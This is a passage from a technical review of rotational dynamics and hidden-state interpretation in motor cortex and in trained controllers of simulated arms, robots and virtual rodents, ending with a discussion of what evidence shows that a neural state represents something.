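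In *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024) showed mathematically that a wave of activity passing through a population is enough to make the population's path rotate in a single condition. Whether many conditions rotate together depends mostly on how the variation between conditions compares with the variation within them.

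They introduced the gyration number to measure shared rotations without first reducing the activity to six components. It comes from the eigenvalues of the matrix (dX/dt)Xᵀ, where X now holds the activity of every neuron. The imaginary part of the leading pair, as a share of the total magnitude of all the eigenvalues, measures rotation, and the real part measures growth or decay. They applied it to 59 recordings from five datasets. The wave model fitted all the datasets well, including recordings from the supplementary motor area during grasping that showed no shared rotation. A wave may therefore be present in nearly every recording, and its presence alone doesn't explain why only some recordings show consistent rotation across conditions.

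The wave account is also compatible with a network that generates the movement by itself. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports rotations in trained recurrent networks and describes them as essentially a by-product of sequential activity. The recurrent connections in such a network may well produce that sequence.

### Surrogate data

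A more general worry is that the smooth activity of many neurons contains so many patterns that some will rotate by chance. Michaels and colleagues note that the principal components of time-shifted signals look like sine waves of increasing frequency, even if no single neuron oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) point out more broadly in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that dimensionality reduction optimizes particular statistical features of the data, and the result may not match the explanation that seems most natural.

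*Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains and uses a control that Elsayed and Cunningham developed for this problem. The control compares the recordings with artificial datasets that share their simple features. In the version called tensor maximum entropy, which *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes in detail, researchers arrange the data in a block with axes for time, neurons and conditions. They calculate the averages and the covariance along each axis, then generate artificial datasets that match these on average and are otherwise as random as possible. These datasets are about as smooth and correlated as the recordings. If the recordings show stronger rotations than nearly all of the artificial datasets, smoothness and correlation are not enough to explain the rotations. According to Kuzmina and colleagues, this control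 confirmed that the dynamical structure was not a by-product of simpler features.

*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* offers separate support for the dynamical view. If each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of a few external variables, a few time courses are enough to reconstruct the activity of every neuron, and the data are simple across neurons. If the population instead follows a linear rule from different starting states, a few population patterns are enough to reconstruct the activity in every condition, and the data are simple across conditions. All the recordings from visual cortex were simplest across neurons, and all those from motor cortex were simplest across conditions, which counts against a simple tuning model of motor cortex. However, the activity of a linear network that steers a linear arm towards a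 fixed target could also be simple across conditions, because the network and the arm together follow one linear rule.

### Networks that rotate without recurrence

A body can therefore be part of the system that rotates. Suppose the units of a network have no connections to one another, and each one copies a weighted sum of the limb's variables s, so that r = Ws. If the limb under the network's control follows ds/dt = As, and W is invertible, then

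dr/dt = W A W⁻¹ r

A regression of dr/dt on r fits perfectly, but the matrix it finds describes the limb.

In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) tested this possibility with trained networks. Their networks had two layers of 500 units and controlled a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The first layer received the joints' angles and angular velocities and the muscles' activity, all delayed by 50 milliseconds. In one task, the network had to bring the arm back after a sudden load pushed it about 3 centimeters away. In another, it waited for a go signal and then reached to one of 32 targets.

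They trained some networks with recurrent connections in both layers and others with none. Without recurrence, a unit retains nothing of its own past activity, so a changing output has to come from changing feedback. These networks still learned both tasks, although the time they took to reach a target varied more. They also still rotated:

| Reaching task | R², skew-symmetric fit | R², unrestricted fit |
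|---|---|---|
| Output layer, with recurrence | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Output layer, without recurrence | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Joint angles and velocities | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Muscle activity | 0.03 | 0.35 |

Without recurrence, the skew-symmetric fit was still significantly better than in surrogate data (p = 0.01), though the unrestricted fit was not (p = 0.15). The surrogate control therefore can't rule out feedback as the source of a rotation. The skew-symmetric fit also depended on the feedback delay. In a second set of reaching networks with no delay, it averaged 0.69 without recurrence and 0.72 with it. At a delay of 100 milliseconds, it averaged 0.42 without recurrence and 0.58 with it.

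The rotation comes from how the joints move. When a joint moves from one resting position to another, its velocity changes first and its position follows. If its position is (1 − cos ωt)/2 for half a cycle, its velocity is proportional to sin ωt, and its path in the plane of position and velocity, suitably scaled, is a half-circle that starts at the origin. A movement in the opposite direction gives a half-circle on the other side of the origin that turns the same way. For these position and velocity signals alone, with no network, the skew-symmetric fit has an R² of 0.5 and the unrestricted fit has an R² of 0.86.

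If this explanation is correct, rotations should weaken when position and velocity no longer follow each other in this way. Kalidindi and colleagues trained additional networks to track a target that moved away at constant speed. After the initial acceleration, the joints' position kept changing but their velocity stayed nearly constant. The R² of the skew-symmetric fit fell to 0.13 in networks with and without recurrence. The recurrent network's rotation was still significant when compared with surrogate data, which shows that a rotation can be statistically significant but very weak.

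For the networks with recurrence, it is harder to determine how much the feedback contributes. A linear model that combined the feedback signals (and, for reaching, the task inputs) predicted the rotating activity of the output layer with an R² of 0.99. But the network's activity also moves the arm and so shapes the feedback, which means the two would be closely correlated whichever caused the other. A more direct measurement showed that feedback supplied about twice as much of the input to first-layer units as the recurrent connections did, though Kalidindi and colleagues warn against applying this ratio to a brain. The networks without recurrence were trained without it from the start, so they show that feedback can be enough, but not that the recurrent networks relied on it.

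Recordings from monkeys that performed the load task supported the same conclusion. The skew-symmetric fit had an R² of 0.41 for 553 neurons in motor cortex and 0.49 for 219 neurons in somatosensory and parietal cortex, areas that process signals from the body. Activity in somatosensory cortex also rotated while two monkeys reached. These areas exchange signals with motor cortex, so the rotation could start in either place, but it is not unique to the area that sends out motor commands.

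Kalidindi and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the pattern-generator hypothesis. Complex activity in motor cortex begins 100 to 150 milliseconds before a reach, too early for feedback about the movement to have caused it. They attribute this early activity to internal processing, which may include input from other brain areas. They also argue that rotations are not trivial, because other researchers found none in the supplementary motor area during reaching or in the hand area of motor cortex during grasping.

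### Rotations in a robot's controller

Chen and colleagues found a different pattern in the recurrent network that controls their robot arm. Activity in the recurrent layer rotated more than surrogate data did, whichever combination of sensor signals the network received. Activity in the linear layer that passes on those signals did not rotate, and neither did the commands to the artificial muscles. When they replaced the recurrent network with a feedforward one, the rotations became much weaker and less coherent, and the arm performed worse.

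This suggests that recurrence contributes to the rotations, but the design does not separate it from feedback. Chen and colleagues changed the type of feedback but never removed it. Their sensors reported the arm tip's position, muscle lengths and joint orientations, but no velocities. According to the argument from joint position and velocity, such signals would rotate little on their own, which may be why the input layer didn't rotate. A recurrent layer can compute velocity from present and past positions, but a feedforward network that receives only the current position can't. The feedforward network's rotations might therefore be weaker because it lacked velocity information rather than recurrence as such. A clearer comparison would give the feedforward network velocity signals and run the recurrent network with its feedback frozen.

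Chen and colleagues also infer that feedback delays don't influence the rotations, because the simulated and physical arms gave similar results. Kalidindi and colleagues varied the delay and found a modest effect. The fastest rotation in their recurrent reaching networks slowed from 1.90 to 1.47 Hz as the delay rose from 0 to 100 milliseconds. The fits in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues used 30 principal components instead of 6, which raises the number of free values in the skew-symmetric matrix from 15 to 435.

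In one experiment, cutting the connections of the units that contributed most to the rotation increased reaching errors more than cutting the connections of random units. These units are evidently useful for reaching, but they would be just as useful if they were passing on feedback, so the result doesn't show that the network generates the movement by itself.

### Same starting state, different activity

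A more direct test of self-generation is whether the system does the same thing each time it starts from the same state, as it must without outside input or noise.

Yin and colleagues applied this reasoning to two people with paralysis, who controlled a cursor through electrodes implanted in motor cortex. By changing how strongly the cursor responded, they made some movements fast (0.4 to 0.8 seconds on average) and others slow (about 2 seconds). Fast and slow movements in the same direction began from similar states. The population activity changed rapidly at the start of a movement, and then its rate of change dropped by about 92%. During slow movements, the activity stayed nearly constant until the cursor reached the target. Yin and colleagues conclude that inputs from outside the local circuit probably sustained this activity, even though the participants received no sensation from a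 moving limb.

The electrodes record only a small fraction of the neurons, so starting states that looked alike may have differed in the unrecorded neurons. Steering a cursor by sight also differs from making a practiced reach, and a self-driven circuit might still account for the first few hundred milliseconds of movement. But the result makes it harder to extend the hypothesis from brief reaches to movement in general.

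### What a rotation licenses

A good skew-symmetric fit shows that the differences between conditions rotate in a consistent direction during the period analyzed. If a permutation test is also significant, fixed delays between tuned neurons probably don't fully explain the rotation. Neither result shows that connections among the recorded units cause the rotation, because activity can rotate in networks without such connections. Rotation also doesn't rule out that the activity reflects movement variables, since a joint's position and velocity rotate too.

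Weak rotations are equally poor evidence that a network lacks recurrence. Activity barely rotated in the recurrent networks that tracked a moving target, and a skew-symmetric matrix fits the two-unit oscillator badly when one unit is much more active than the other. Researchers can test a trained network directly by freezing the feedback halfway through a reach, or cutting the recurrent connections without retraining, and seeing whether the activity keeps rotating.

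## What do hidden states track when the network controls a body?

A network that controls a body, unlike one that only has to output muscle activity, needs information about where the arm ends up, and its sensors rarely supply all of it. The robot arm of Chen and colleagues, for example, has no velocity sensors, so its tip gives the same reading at a given point whether it is moving left or right, although the two cases may need opposite commands. Only the hidden state, which keeps a trace of earlier readings, can distinguish them. Sensor readings can also arrive late. In the arm model of Shahbazi and colleagues, the delay means that a hand moving at half a meter per second is 3.5 centimeters past its reported position.

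Almani and colleagues describe how engineers deal with delayed, noisy and incomplete sensors. The Kalman filter keeps a running estimate ŝ of the body's state and updates it at every step:

ŝₜ₊₁ = A ŝₜ + B zₜ + L(yₜ − C ŝₜ)

The first two terms predict the next state from the current estimate and a copy of the command z. The last term corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual sensor reading y and the expected one, and L sets the size of the correction. The filter is a small recurrent network with linear units, so we might expect the hidden state of a trained controller to do something similar.

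### The body as part of the dynamics

Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, a review of simulated animals, describe behavior as the product of two linked feedback loops, one between the nervous system and the body and one between the body and its surroundings. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, write such a loop as four equations. With s for the body's state and x for the hidden state, they are

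ds/dt = f(s) + g(s) z

y = ψ(s) + v

dx/dt = F(x, y)

z = π(x)

Here f(s) is how the body would move without any commands, for example under gravity, and g(s) is the effect of each command in the current posture. The function ψ determines what the sensors measure, and v is their noise. The last two equations describe the network and its readout.

Around a steady posture, small displacements of body and network follow a joint linear system:

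dδs/dt = A δs + G δx

dδx/dt = K δs + M δx

M is the Jacobian of the network alone, which researchers get by holding the input fixed and linearizing. G describes the network's effect on the body, and K describes the body's effect on the network through the sensors. If either G or K is zero, the eigenvalues of the whole system are those of A and M. Otherwise they can be completely different.

Suppose a network has one unit, whose activity x sets the velocity of a limb, ds/dt = bx. The unit receives the limb's position s with a negative sign, dx/dt = −bs, with b = 12.57 per second. These are the equations of the two-unit oscillator, with the limb in place of the second unit, so the limb swings back and forth twice per second. But if we hold the sensor signal fixed, the unit's activity only rises or falls at a constant rate. The network's one eigenvalue is zero, so no analysis of the network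 alone would find the 2 Hz rhythm.

Delayed feedback can produce a rhythm even if the controller has no memory. If the controller moves the limb at −k times the position it had 70 milliseconds ago, the limb settles when k is small. Above about 22 per second it swings ever more widely, at about 3.6 Hz near the threshold. (The networks of Kalidindi and colleagues that rotated without recurrent connections are a trained example of activity that depends on the loop.)

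Chen and colleagues' robot arm shows how useful the feedback loop can be. When they disabled up to three of its artificial muscles, the arm still reached its targets with errors below 5 millimeters, without retraining. A fixed sequence of commands would probably have missed, because the remaining muscles had to compensate for the disabled ones.

Their controller also developed something like a preparatory phase, although it was trained without an imposed delay. A local linear approximation fitted its activity with an R² of 0.9 to 1.0. In this approximation, activity first changed mostly along output-null directions, then gradually turned towards directions that affect the muscles. More than half of the variance in each phase lay outside the other phase's subspace. This is weak evidence that the network learned to separate the phases, because two unrelated low-dimensional subspaces among 512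 units would overlap very little.

### A walking robot

In *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023) looked for the patterns known from monkeys in a network controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The network has a recurrent layer of 128 gated units, called long short-term memory (LSTM) cells, and outputs torques for 12 joints. Its 176 inputs include the commanded velocity, the body's actual velocity and orientation, each joint's angle and speed, and 140 terrain measurements. Rush and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it to follow commanded velocities on increasingly difficult ground and with random pushes.

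While the robot walked forward at 2 meters per second, the recurrent state followed a smooth, nearly elliptical loop with low tangling, meaning that similar states changed in similar ways. The torques traced a figure of eight and were more tangled. Earlier networks with this pattern had learned to reproduce recorded muscle activity, but this one received no biological data.

Rush and colleagues then changed the robot's velocity abruptly for a single time step. The recurrent state left its loop and returned within one to two gait cycles. They take this as confirmation of a stable limit cycle. This trial of one robot suggests that the robot and its network together have such a cycle, but it doesn't show that the network has one by itself. The sensors measure nearly all of the body's motion, so as the robot returned to its usual gait, the normal feedback would have pulled the hidden state back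 to its loop.

The training method is another reason to be careful, because it traced errors back through only four time steps, or 80 milliseconds, which is less than a fifth of a stride. The network could still have learned to generate a full cycle, but it is plausible that the legs' movement helps produce the rhythm. To test this, researchers could hold the sensor readings constant and see whether the network keeps cycling, or displace the hidden state while the network receives a recording of normal feedback.

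Rush and colleagues also compared walking forwards with walking backwards, walking left with walking right, and turning left with turning right. In each pair, the recurrent loops were well separated while the torque paths partly overlapped. This resembles motor cortex during forward and backward cycling. But in monkeys, the muscle signals for the two directions rotate in opposite senses while the cortical activity rotates in the same sense. In the robot, both the torques and the recurrent activity rotated in opposite senses, and tangling stayed low only because the two recurrent loops were far apart.

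The match was also looser for speed. Across seven speeds from 0.8 to 2 meters per second, the loops mainly stretched as the robot sped up, and in the three largest components they did not form the stack of ellipses seen in cycling. A stack did appear when Rush and colleagues replaced the third component with an axis chosen to separate the speeds as much as possible. Such an axis can exist even if speed has only a small effect on the activity, so the stack is weaker evidence here than in the cycling networks. Speed is also less directly tied to the rhythm in walking, because the robot speeds up partly by taking longer strides. Its stride frequency rose by only about 30% while its speed more than doubled.

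When the network also received its own previous torques as input, its activity was more tangled. This fits the idea that the hidden state supplies information missing from the inputs. The previous torques already indicate the phase of the stride, so the recurrent state may have less to track, though Rush and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Virtual rodents

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained one network to control a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom. The rat had four tasks: jumping over gaps, collecting objects in a maze, escaping from a hilly bowl, and tapping a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart. The network received images from a camera on the rat's head and signals from its body, but no cue that identified the task.

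The network had two recurrent parts. The "core" learned only to estimate future reward, and the "policy" layers used the core's output, along with signals from the body, to choose actions. Core units typically fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds, and policy units over less than a second. Core activity differed strongly between tasks, while the policy layers partly reused activity patterns for movements that several tasks shared.

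To find out what each part encoded, Merel and colleagues divided the behavior into 50 clusters and measured how similar the network's average activity was for every pair of clusters. They did the same for descriptions of the movement, such as joint speeds or forces, and compared the two sets of similarities. The policy layers matched fast movements best. The core matched movement less well, and it matched slow movements better than fast ones. But even the policy layer closest to the output showed no strong encoding of movement variables or forces.

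Here "encoding" means that the overall arrangement of the activity resembles that of the variable. The measure gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most, so it can miss a variable that accounts for little of the variation. The last policy layer must contain the information that determines the network's actions, because the network computes them from that layer. The finding therefore describes which signals are large, and it agrees with the small muscle commands in the cycling networks.

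This study compared the virtual rodent with known features of real rats, but not with recordings of their brains. Aldarondo and colleagues (2024, summarized by Almani and colleagues) recorded the whole-body movements of freely moving rats and trained a virtual rat to imitate them. They then compared the activity of its networks with recordings from the real rats' motor cortex and dorsal striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting and controlling movement. The networks' activity fitted the recordings better than representational models based on movement variables did.

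The imitating network is an inverse dynamics model, which computes the actions needed to produce a desired movement from the body's current state. It therefore has information that a description of the movement may lack. Holding a limb still takes almost no muscle torque if the limb hangs straight down, but a torque of mgl if it is horizontal, where m is the limb's mass, g is gravitational acceleration and l is the distance from the joint to the limb's center of mass. The velocity is zero in both cases, so a neuron tuned only to velocity would respond identically. Adding position distinguishes these two cases, but in a walking rat the required action depends on a combination of many variables, including which feet are on the ground, and a network trained to imitate the movement has to learn how they combine.

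The better fit is good evidence that neural activity in these areas depends on how the body must be controlled to produce a movement, as well as on the movement itself. It is weaker evidence that either area computes inverse dynamics, because an untrained network with the same inputs might also predict some of the neural activity. The result also depends on the simulated body, and Wang-Chen and Ramdya point out that modelers often have to leave actuator strength as a free parameter because it is difficult to measure.

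### The hidden state as a co-state

Researchers usually explain a controller's memory as an estimate of the body's state, as in a Kalman filter, or more generally of the probability of each possible state. Leeftink and colleagues propose that the hidden state needs to carry only what the best action depends on, which is how the remaining cost would change if the body's state were slightly different.

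Let the controller minimize a total cost

J = Φ(s(T)) + ∫ [q(s) + c(z)] dt

where q penalizes undesirable states, c penalizes effort, and Φ penalizes a bad final state at time T. The value function V(s, t) is the lowest cost still to come from state s at time t. Its gradient ∇V lists how much that cost rises for a small increase in each body variable.

Pontryagin's minimum principle, a classic result in control theory, finds the same quantity by another route. Any real movement obeys ds/dt = f + gz, so the expression λ·(f + gz − ds/dt) is always zero, and we can add it to the integral without changing J. The multiplier λ, called the co-state, has one entry for each body variable. Define the control-Hamiltonian as

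H = q(s) + c(z) + λ·(f(s) + g(s) z)

The total cost is then Φ plus the integral of H − λ·ds/dt. A small change δz in the commands also changes the path by some δs. After integration by parts, every term that contains δs disappears if we choose λ so that

dλ/dt = −∂H/∂s, with λ(T) = ∇Φ at the final state

This leaves the integral of (∂H/∂z)·δz. At the optimum, no small change in the commands can lower the cost, so ∂H/∂z must be zero throughout. (If the commands have limits, the more general rule is that they minimize H at every moment.) Along an optimal path, λ equals ∇V wherever V is differentiable.

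When effort costs ½zᵀRz, the best command is

z = −R⁻¹ g(s)ᵀ λ

A body might have two variables, forward lean and forward velocity. If the remaining cost rises by 3 per unit of lean and 0.5 per unit of velocity, the co-state is (3, 0.5). If a command of size 1 adds 2 units of velocity per second and doesn't affect lean directly, then gᵀλ = 2 × 0.5 = 1. With R = 1, the best command is −1, which slows the body down.

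Leeftink and colleagues noticed that these equations have the form of a recurrent network. Written out, the co-state equation is

dλ/dt = −∇q − (∇ₛ ds/dt) λ

where ∇ₛ ds/dt is the matrix of derivatives of the body's motion with respect to its state. The right-hand side is affine in λ (a constant plus a linear term), even if the body itself is highly nonlinear. A network whose update is affine in its hidden state can therefore carry a linear copy of the co-state, x = Tλ, with T a fixed matrix. They prove that such a network produces the optimal commands if it has noiseless access to the full state, its weights match the terms above, and its hidden state starts at exactly the right value.

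The proof shows that the copy stays exact once it is exact. It does not show that errors die out. Take a limb with ds/dt = z and a running cost of ½s² + ½z² over a very long movement. The value function is ½s², so the co-state is λ = s and the best command is −λ. A network that simply runs the co-state equation forward gives the coupled system

ds/dt = −x

dx/dt = −s

Its eigenvalues are −1 and +1, so the slightest error in the starting value grows until control fails.

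Leeftink and colleagues' analysis of noisy sensors provides a remedy. For a linear body with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, they set the network's state x to Pŝ, where ŝ is the Kalman estimate of the body's state and P is the matrix that turns a state into its co-state. In the example, P = 1, and a correction gain of 5 gives the network equation dx/dt = 5s − 6x. The combined system of limb and network now has eigenvalues −1 and −5, so errors decay to zero.

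The two accounts of memory can coincide in this linear case, and only a nonlinear problem can separate them. If λ = Ps and P is invertible, a probe that can decode the body's state can decode the co-state equally well. Leeftink and colleagues accept this and describe the two accounts as nested.

### Can a probe find the co-state?

The researchers used the FitzHugh-Nagumo system, a two-variable model of a neuron's voltage, as the control problem. Without control, the system follows a limit cycle, and the task is to bring it to rest. The network receives only the voltage and has to infer the other variable. The researchers calculated 500 optimal paths with their co-states, ran trained networks from the same starting points, and fitted a linear probe from the 64-unit hidden state to the optimal co-state. The R² values below are for held-out paths.

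The baseline is a linear probe from the system's true state to the co-state. Its R² on the optimal paths is 0.87, the best a linear probe could do if the memory contained only a perfect copy of the state. Leeftink and colleagues recalculated this baseline for the states each network visited, and the margins in parentheses are relative to the recalculated values.

| Recurrent cell | Affine in the hidden state? | Trained on reward only | With the added loss |
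|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 0.727 (−0.140) | 0.932 (+0.066) |
| GRU | no | 0.870 (+0.003) | 0.950 (+0.088) |
| minGRU | yes | 0.885 (+0.024) | 0.915 (+0.055) |
| minLSTM | yes | 0.864 (+0.003) | 0.920 (+0.060) |
| LRU | yes | 0.865 (+0.008) | 0.867 (+0.033) |
| S6 | yes | 0.909 (+0.049) | 0.920 (+0.060) |

With ordinary training, only S6 clearly exceeded the baseline. The added loss trains a linear projection of the hidden state to match the gradient of the value estimated by the critic, a second network used in training. With this loss, every design except LRU clearly exceeded the baseline. The co-state reading therefore mostly describes what a network can be trained to do, and the right kind of recurrence is neither necessary nor sufficient. The standard motor network with a curved activation function is not affine in its hidden state either, so the exact construction doesn't cover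 it.

Even the positive margins don't establish that the network computes a value gradient. The optimal co-state is a function of the state and time, so a hidden state that contained nonlinear functions of the state, or a trace of the elapsed time, could beat a linear baseline without computing one. Comparing against nonlinear functions of state and time would be a stricter test. The readout was also linear, and the optimal command is proportional to one of the two co-state variables whenever the command is within its limits. Any good controller should therefore make that variable partly decodable, just as the reaching network of Michaels and colleagues had to make velocity decodable.

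The added loss improved control on two simulated humanoid robots, raising the average return for all three recurrent designs tested, though only marginally for S6. Leeftink and colleagues did not decode optimal co-states from these robots, so the experiments show that the loss is useful but not what the hidden states contain. The value function may also have no gradient when a foot hits the ground.

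### Controllers that collapse onto a short cycle

Both accounts of memory assume that the hidden state carries detailed information about the task, but some controllers' hidden states may carry much less. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary recurrent networks with networks in which each unit either excites or inhibits all the units it connects to, as most biological neurons do. One task was Lunar Lander, in which the network lands a simulated spacecraft by switching its engines on and off.

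In a recorded stretch of a landing, the ordinary network's activity jittered rapidly and repetitively, while the constrained network's was smoother and more varied. Wang and colleagues interpret the jitter as a sign that the activity had collapsed onto a low-dimensional limit cycle. They also used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, to divide each network's activity into a few recurring states. The ordinary network's states shared much less information with the researchers' hand-defined phases of the landing than the constrained network's did. Both networks performed better than chance, but the constrained one earned more reward.

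The evidence for a limit cycle is indirect because it comes from how the activity looks, not from a calculation of the cycle or its stability. The jitter might also be useful, since an engine that can only be on or off has to switch rapidly to produce an intermediate average thrust. The cycle could therefore involve the spacecraft as well as the network.

Low shared information doesn't prove that the hidden state lacks task information. Suppose one unit alternates between +10 and −10 at every step while another slowly follows the spacecraft's height with values between 0 and 1. PCA would attribute nearly all the variance to the alternation, and a two-state hidden Markov model would probably just label the alternating values. A linear probe could still read the height perfectly from the second unit. If the network had instead collapsed, so that every unit repeated the same few values whatever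 the spacecraft did, no probe could recover the height.

A poor probe score on a controller like this may therefore reflect the controller more than the probe, so researchers should check for short cycles before trying more complicated probes. Recording only every second step would make a two-step cycle look like a fixed point. An ordinary fixed-point search can also miss the cycle, but a search for states that recur after two steps will find it.

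A recurrent state that follows a limit cycle can still carry useful information. The walking robot's state also follows a loop, but the loop's position and size vary with the direction and speed of walking, so a probe could detect these differences.

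## How do researchers decide that a state represents something?

In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) say that a pattern of neural activity represents information about the world if it serves to convey that information to later stages of processing, which use it to produce successful behavior. If a probe can read walking speed from a controller's hidden state, that shows the information is there, but not that the state represents speed in this sense.

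Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, and Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, examine in more detail what evidence such a claim needs. Together, the three papers suggest four tests, each harder to pass than the one before:

1. A decoder can recover the variable from the state.
2. Changing the state changes behavior.
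3. The rest of the system uses the state as information about that variable.
4. The state can be wrong about the variable, and this explains errors in behavior.

Baker and colleagues don't think everyone must apply all four. In machine learning, for example, hidden activity often counts as a representation of the input simply because it depends on the input. But researchers risk implying more than they have shown. At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues informally asked visitors to their poster what they meant by representation. Some had a more demanding idea in mind than the one they used in their publications, and nobody reported the opposite.

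### How much information, and about what?

Pohl and colleagues divide the evidence from decoding into three quantities. Let s be the variable of interest, n some other variable, and r the state. The entropy H(s) measures the uncertainty about s in bits, and the mutual information I(s; r) is the number of bits by which knowing r reduces it. Then

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

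invariance to n = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

The vertical bar means "when s is already known".

Suppose a network reaches in eight directions at two speeds, with all 16 combinations equally likely, and its state has a different value for each combination. The direction has 3 bits of entropy and the state has 4. The state determines the direction, so its sensitivity to direction is 1. Its specificity is 3/4, because one of its 4 bits is about speed. Its invariance to speed is 0, because speed explains all the variation in the state that remains once we know the direction.

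A complete hidden state will nearly always look like this, since it has to carry everything the task requires. Claims about representation are therefore usually about one direction or subspace of the activity, which may be much more specific. (Estimating these quantities is difficult when activity is continuous. In practice, a probe's accuracy usually stands in for sensitivity.)

A successful linear probe provides slightly more evidence because, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out, it shows that a single downstream neuron with enough connections could also read the variable. Pohl and colleagues doubt that representations have to be linear, because a brain can also compute with information in more complicated formats. A recurrent network can do this too, since it can transform its state over several time steps before using it.

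### From causes to errors

Decoding information from a state can't establish that the system uses that information, because use is a causal relation. Pohl and colleagues cite a classic experiment on MT, an area of the visual cortex that responds to motion. When researchers stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, monkeys tended to report motion in that direction. This is better evidence of use than a general loss of performance would have been, because the change in behavior matched what the activity was proposed to represent.

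Baker and colleagues use the frog to show why the match matters. A stroke could disrupt a frog's attempts to catch prey without affecting anything that represents prey. Stimulating exactly the right neurons might make the frog snap at a worm that isn't there. Even then, researchers could disagree about whether the activity represented "food" or "small moving object", as they still do for the frog.

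Suppose researchers replace a reaching network's preparatory state for a 30-degree target with its state for a 60-degree target. A well-formed reach at 60 degrees would show that the rest of the network uses the state as information about where to reach. Spoiling the reach by adding noise to the state would show only that the reach depends on the state.

Errors provide another test of whether a state represents something. Suppose the target is at 30 degrees, but noise leaves the network in its usual state for 25 degrees, and the reach goes to 25 degrees. The state then explains why the network missed and by how much. If the network had been in its usual state for 30 degrees and still missed, the fault would lie downstream. Baker and colleagues call this second case misuse and treat it as another kind of misrepresentation.

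Measuring only how much information a state carries would reveal neither kind of error. People who put on prism glasses at first reach to the wrong side of an object, although their visual system still carries much information about where the object is. The visual signal is wrong only relative to how the rest of the system uses it.

Motor networks add a complication because much of their activity may specify what to do rather than describe how things are. The preparatory state in the example was wrong if it was a report of the target's position, but if it was a command, the network carried it out perfectly. Pohl and colleagues limit their framework to features of the environment and say that motor commands and goals would need separate treatment.

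### The oscillator with a copied unit

The two-unit oscillator shows how far each test gets us. Add the third unit described earlier, which follows x₂ but sends no connections to the others:

dx₃/dt = 100 (x₂ − x₃)

The output x₁ changes at a rate of −b x₂, with b = 12.57 per second. A probe can read the output's velocity almost perfectly from either x₂ or its copy, x₃. Clamping x₂ at zero freezes the output at its current value, and clamping it at 0.5 makes the output fall steadily at about 6.3 per second. Clamping x₃ at any value has no effect on the output. Both variables therefore pass the decoding test, but only x₂ passes the causal test.

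During normal operation, x₂ is proportional to the output's velocity and also equal to the output 125 milliseconds earlier, so we could call it a velocity signal or a memory of position. Velocity is the better label because it still fits after a sudden push to x₂. The output's velocity changes at once to match the new value, whereas x₂ does not equal the earlier output again until another 125 milliseconds have passed.

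This is still a strange kind of representation, because x₂ can't be wrong. The equation dx₁/dt = −b x₂ makes the output move at whatever velocity x₂ specifies, so x₂ can't cause an output error by misrepresenting that velocity. The copy can be wrong, for instance while we clamp it, but nothing depends on it. We can describe x₂ completely as half of an oscillator and predict the effect of every clamp and push from that description. At most, x₂ is an instruction that always sets the output's velocity.

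Compare this with a unit that estimates the velocity of a limb. Let p be the limb's position relative to its target in meters, and suppose the network accelerates the limb by

−100 p − 20 v̂

where v̂ is the unit's estimate of velocity. With an accurate estimate, the limb settles on the target. If the estimate is always 0.1 meters per second too high, the limb settles 2 centimeters away, at p = −0.02, where the pull towards the target balances the braking against a movement that isn't happening. Correcting the estimate removes the error. This unit passes all four tests for velocity, because its activity has to match something that it doesn't fix by itself.

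### The case for doing without representation

Critics would reply that the equations also describe the limb and its controller completely. According to a Simons Foundation article (2021), many motor researchers think the motor system only has to produce movements and doesn't need to track their parameters. In a reply to reviewers of his book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea describes a fundamental objection from the neuroscientist John Krakauer, who opposes positing representations where behavior doesn't seem to require them.

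Mangalam (2025), in *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, argues that researchers can describe almost any behavior as if it used an internal representation, if their model is flexible enough. In a system as interconnected as the brain, nearly any signal will correlate with behavior under some conditions, so correlations are weak evidence of representation. And if a representation needs something inside the brain to interpret it, that interpreter would seem to need representations of its own, and so on without end. He would instead explain movement by the continuous interaction of nervous system, body and surroundings.

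The objection is even stronger for trained networks than for brains. We already have a trained network's complete equations, including every weight, so calling x₂ a velocity signal doesn't let us predict anything new. Sussillo and colleagues relied on similar reasoning when they denied that their muscle-activity network represents velocity.

The worry about an endless series of interpreters is the easiest to answer. Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation as whatever process takes it as input and performs the task. In the limb example, the user is the weighted sum that sets the acceleration, and it doesn't have to understand anything.

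Philosophers have debated the wider issue using the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which partly closes the steam valve. Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a dynamical system can regulate itself without representations. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that representations have a place in explaining the governor, since the angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed and the valve uses it. He also thought that the deeper disagreement was about what an explanation should look like, and that dynamical explanations could supplement the more familiar kind.

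The best practical argument for keeping the concept of representation is that it helps explain errors. Bielecka and Miłkowski argue in *Representationalism and Rationality* that we need misrepresentation to explain how agents learn from mistakes and why some of their actions fail. The limb's equations predict that it will stop 2 centimeters short, but they don't by themselves identify which term is wrong. Describing v̂ as an estimate of velocity lets us identify it as the faulty term and indicates what its correct value would be.

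Baker and colleagues add that representations are hardest to avoid when behavior depends on something absent. A network that reaches to a target after the target has disappeared can't get the target's position from current input, so some internal state has to stand in for it.

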